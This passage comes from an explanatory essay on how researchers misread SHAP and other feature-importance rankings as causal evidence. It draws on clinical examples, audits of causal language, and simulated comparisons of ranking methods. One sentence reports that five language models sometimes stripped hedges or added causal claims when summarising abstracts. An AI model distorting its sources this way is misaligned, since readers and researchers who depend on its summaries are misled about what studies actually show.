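A reader could also mistake the point where the age curve crosses zero for a biological threshold. The average SHAP value for age falls below zero between 37 and 38. Zero on this scale corresponds to the average prediction for the clinic's patients, so the crossing point would probably be later at a clinic with older patients.

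A disclaimer can also appear alongside methods that suggest the results are confirmatory. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a paper on brain hemorrhage, calls its SHAP results "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory" in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis".

### How often authors overstate

An audit of 150 papers in business research found that 42% used explanations of a model to draw conclusions about the data. Authors typically wrote that a feature had a positive or negative impact on the outcome, or that one feature was more important than another. Such conclusions are sometimes correct, because some scores establish an association under the right conditions, but the word "impact" suggests a cause.

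*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three statements that have appeared in applied papers and that it considers unsupported without strong assumptions:

- The feature caused the prediction.
- Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution.
- One feature is more important than another for the underlying phenomenon.

It is too strict about the first, because a value entered into a program does help cause the output. The second is wrong even for simple models. In the earlier bicycle example, temperature had a SHAP value of −200 on a winter day, but raising the temperature by one degree that day would increase the prediction by 100.

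Researchers also seldom measure how uncertain their explanations are. *CLE-SH* (2024) surveyed medical papers that use SHAP and found only one that applied statistics to the SHAP values, though not to check the results.

Larger audits cover observational research in general. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) used a trained classifier on 81,132 conclusions from abstracts and found causal claims in 31.0%. It counted hedged claims such as "may increase" as correlational, and counting them as causal would have given a higher figure.

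In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania examined social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which capture a single point in time. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* reports that 46% of the articles used causal language. The University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License* puts the number of articles at 194,631 and reports that the share using causal language rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. The researchers measured the wording of titles and abstracts. They did not measure whether the causal claims were false, and they did not select articles for using feature rankings.

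The same team tested how 1,105 people read such abstracts. Readers often took causal phrasing as a sign of causal evidence, but less often when a label stated the study's method or when the abstract used associational wording, according to the results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). Careful wording in the abstract probably helps readers more than a caveat deep in the discussion section. Five language models sometimes removed hedges or added causal claims in their summaries, though prompts that urged caution reduced this.

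### When explanations disagree

Analysts who try several methods often get different rankings. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues showed that common explanation methods frequently disagree about the same prediction, and that practitioners tend to settle these disagreements with ad hoc rules of thumb.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a more principled way to handle disagreement between methods. Two methods with the same estimand must converge as the data grow, so methods that keep disagreeing have different estimands. An analyst should therefore first check whether the estimands differ. If they do, the analyst should use the method whose estimand matches the research question. If they don't, the gap between the results is a sign of estimation error and should be included in the reported uncertainty.

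Fu and colleagues got different rankings from two importance measures. By gain, a relative of impurity importance, embryo quality ranked first and age third. By SHAP value, age ranked first (0.494) and embryo quality second (0.451). They suggest that embryo quality discriminates better across the population, while age matters more for individual patients.

The comparison doesn't support that explanation, because both numbers are totals or averages over many patients. The gain score also came from a model with all the candidate features, while the SHAP score came from another with only eight. The embryo quality variable combines quality with the number of embryos transferred, which is a separate feature in the model, so the method affects how importance is divided between them.

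*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* advises using other methods alongside SHAP to confirm that an interpretation is robust. Comparing methods helps find rankings that depend on the method, but agreement is weak confirmation. In the example with two blood markers, permutation importance and LOCO both ranked a feature unrelated to the disease first. Methods applied to the same data are also subject to the same confounding.

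Importance rankings can also depend on the kind of model. Bukhari, Rosenfield and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting treatment response to cognitive behavior therapy in social anxiety disorder*, trained four kinds of model on data from 157 patients. The models were about equally accurate, but the importance of specific features varied among them. The researchers therefore compared whole groups of features, which gave a more stable finding than any ranking of single questions. Scores and answers from one anxiety questionnaire explained about 26% of the variance in improvement, and no other group added anything.

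It still isn't clear what the finding means, because improvement was the change in the total score on that same questionnaire. If scores before and after treatment have equal variance and a correlation of r, the first score alone explains this share of the variance in the change:

(1 − r)/2

With r = 0.5, that is 25%. A patient whose first score was high partly by chance will tend to show improvement regardless of the therapy's effect. The questionnaire's importance could therefore reflect its role in defining the outcome as much as who benefits from therapy.

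### Testing top-ranked features in new data

Repeating an analysis on the data that suggested a hypothesis can't replace a test on new data. Buijsman describes a method that learns causal graphs with neural networks. One arrow that was not in the true graph appeared in 95 of 100 runs.

Zhang and colleagues' tables can be used for a small test of this kind. They selected nine features using patients from two hospitals, then applied the model to 107 patients from a third, of whom 21 had a recurrence. One table compares patients with and without a recurrence on each feature.

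| Feature | Training data: recurrence / none | Third hospital: recurrence / none | p < 0.05 in third hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procalcitonin, median | 22.3 / 2.55 | 18.8 / 4.3 | Yes |
| Organ dysfunction score, median | 4 / 2 | 6 / 2 | Yes |
| Type 2 diabetes | 65% / 39% | 48% / 51% | No |
| Cancer | 34% / 9% | 43% / 1% | Yes |
| Biliary disease | 42% / 16% | 43% / 9% | Yes |
| Septic shock | 30% / 7% | 24% / 2% | Yes |
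| Fibrinogen, median | 5.47 / 5.9 | 4.55 / 5.66 | Yes |
| Multiple abscesses | 19% / 11% | 24% / 16% | No |
| Age in years (median in training, mean in third hospital) | 64 / 61 | 63.1 / 63.0 | No |

Six of the nine features were again associated with recurrence, or five after a Bonferroni correction. Diabetes, one of the top three features by SHAP value, was not. There were only 21 recurrences, and the 95% interval for the diabetes difference runs from about −27 to 20 percentage points, so a moderate association remains possible. Diabetes could also help predict recurrence in combination with other features.

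The model itself did well at the third hospital, with an AUROC of 0.90. A model can therefore predict well for new patients even if one of its top-ranked features shows no association among them.

This comparison tests association, not causation. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues ran an experiment on a ranked feature, and two retrospective studies can't show how often such features turn out to be causes.

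Another design compares the top of a ranking with known causes. *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence* did this for lung nodules, checking the 20 causes with the highest SHAP values against a reference list. It trained each model with 100 random seeds, which shows how much the results vary by chance in training. However, the comparison measures only how well the ranking recovers known causes, so a real cause that nobody has found yet would count as an error.

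### How strict causal standards should be

A causal diagram may be worth requiring even when a ranking only suggests what to test. Ecologists have a similar debate about causal methods. In *Seven myths about causal inference in ecology*, Dee, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) respond to skepticism about these methods in their field. They argue that the methods don't compete with ordinary ecological research and are valuable because they make researchers state and justify the assumptions under which an association would be causal. Debate should then focus on whether those assumptions are credible.

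A skeptic can fairly object to estimating effects from a causal diagram of a system with dozens of interacting species, on the grounds that nobody knows enough to draw a credible one and a poor one makes guesswork look scientific. The objection is weaker against writing the assumptions down, since readers can reject an assumption only if they can see it.

Researchers often use causal language even when they don't explicitly address a causal question. *Position* (2024) cites a review of 199 systematic reviews of observational studies. In that review, 57% of the systematic reviews explicitly addressed causal questions, and about half of the others used causal language.

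Large data sets make the issue more pressing. With 500,000 records, even a correlation of 0.005 is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. A very slight confounder could produce a correlation that small, so a long list of significant features may contain few causes. Yoo and Ioannidis (2026), in *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, provide guidance and worked examples on four main statistical pitfalls in research with large data sets.

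Choosing an experiment should require less justification than recommending a treatment. Researchers can explore without a full causal diagram, but they can still say which features might be effects of the outcome and which obvious confounders are missing. This takes little effort and can prevent a useless experiment.

### What a ranking adds to simpler lists

A ranking should be compared with the list that researchers would have used without it, such as known risk factors or the features most correlated with the outcome. The clinical rankings add little to such lists. Zhang and colleagues kept only features that passed three filters, one of which tested each feature separately. Ten of the 24 candidates passed that test, and the two machine-learning filters removed only one of those ten. The researchers had also left out variables that earlier research and clinical expertise suggested were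 irrelevant, so the ranking could not have shown that any of them mattered.

Fu and colleagues' ranking mostly confirms what doctors already knew, that age and embryo quality matter. The paper's comparison of models is more informative. With only features known before treatment, a boosted model had an AUROC of 0.693 and a logistic regression 0.691. The boosted model reached 0.761 with the eight selected features, several of which describe the embryos. The improvement therefore came from better information rather than a more flexible algorithm.

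A ranking that accounts for other features can still find causes that correlations hide. Suppose that

Y = C1 + 0.6·C2 + noise

where C1, C2 and the noise are independent with variance 1. The data also contain nine proxies of C1, each equal to C1 plus noise of variance 0.25, that have no effect on Y.

| Feature | Variance explained alone | LOCO score |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Each of the nine proxies | 0.80 | 0 |
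| C2 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

A researcher who can run only two experiments and chooses features by their correlation ranking will test C1 and a useless proxy, because C2 ranks last among the eleven features. If she uses the LOCO ranking, she will test both causes. This advantage depends on having enough data. With 100 test cases, the standard error of C1's LOCO score is about 0.03, as large as the score itself, so a proxy could easily outrank C1.

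Correlations do better in other cases. In the earlier example with a cause A and a marker E, LOCO gave A almost no importance, but A was clearly correlated with the outcome. Researchers can reduce both risks by removing features that they know arise after the outcome and then drawing candidates from both lists.

A laboratory could check whether rankings improve its choice of experiments by testing the top features from a ranking, the top features by correlation and a random selection, then comparing how many in each group have an effect. If 20% of the ranked features and 2% of the random ones had an effect, about 45 experiments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 15% of the features chosen by correlation had an effect, the same chance of showing that the ranking does better would require about 900 experiments per group. A study large enough to show that a ranking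 beats random selection could therefore be too small to show whether it beats correlation.
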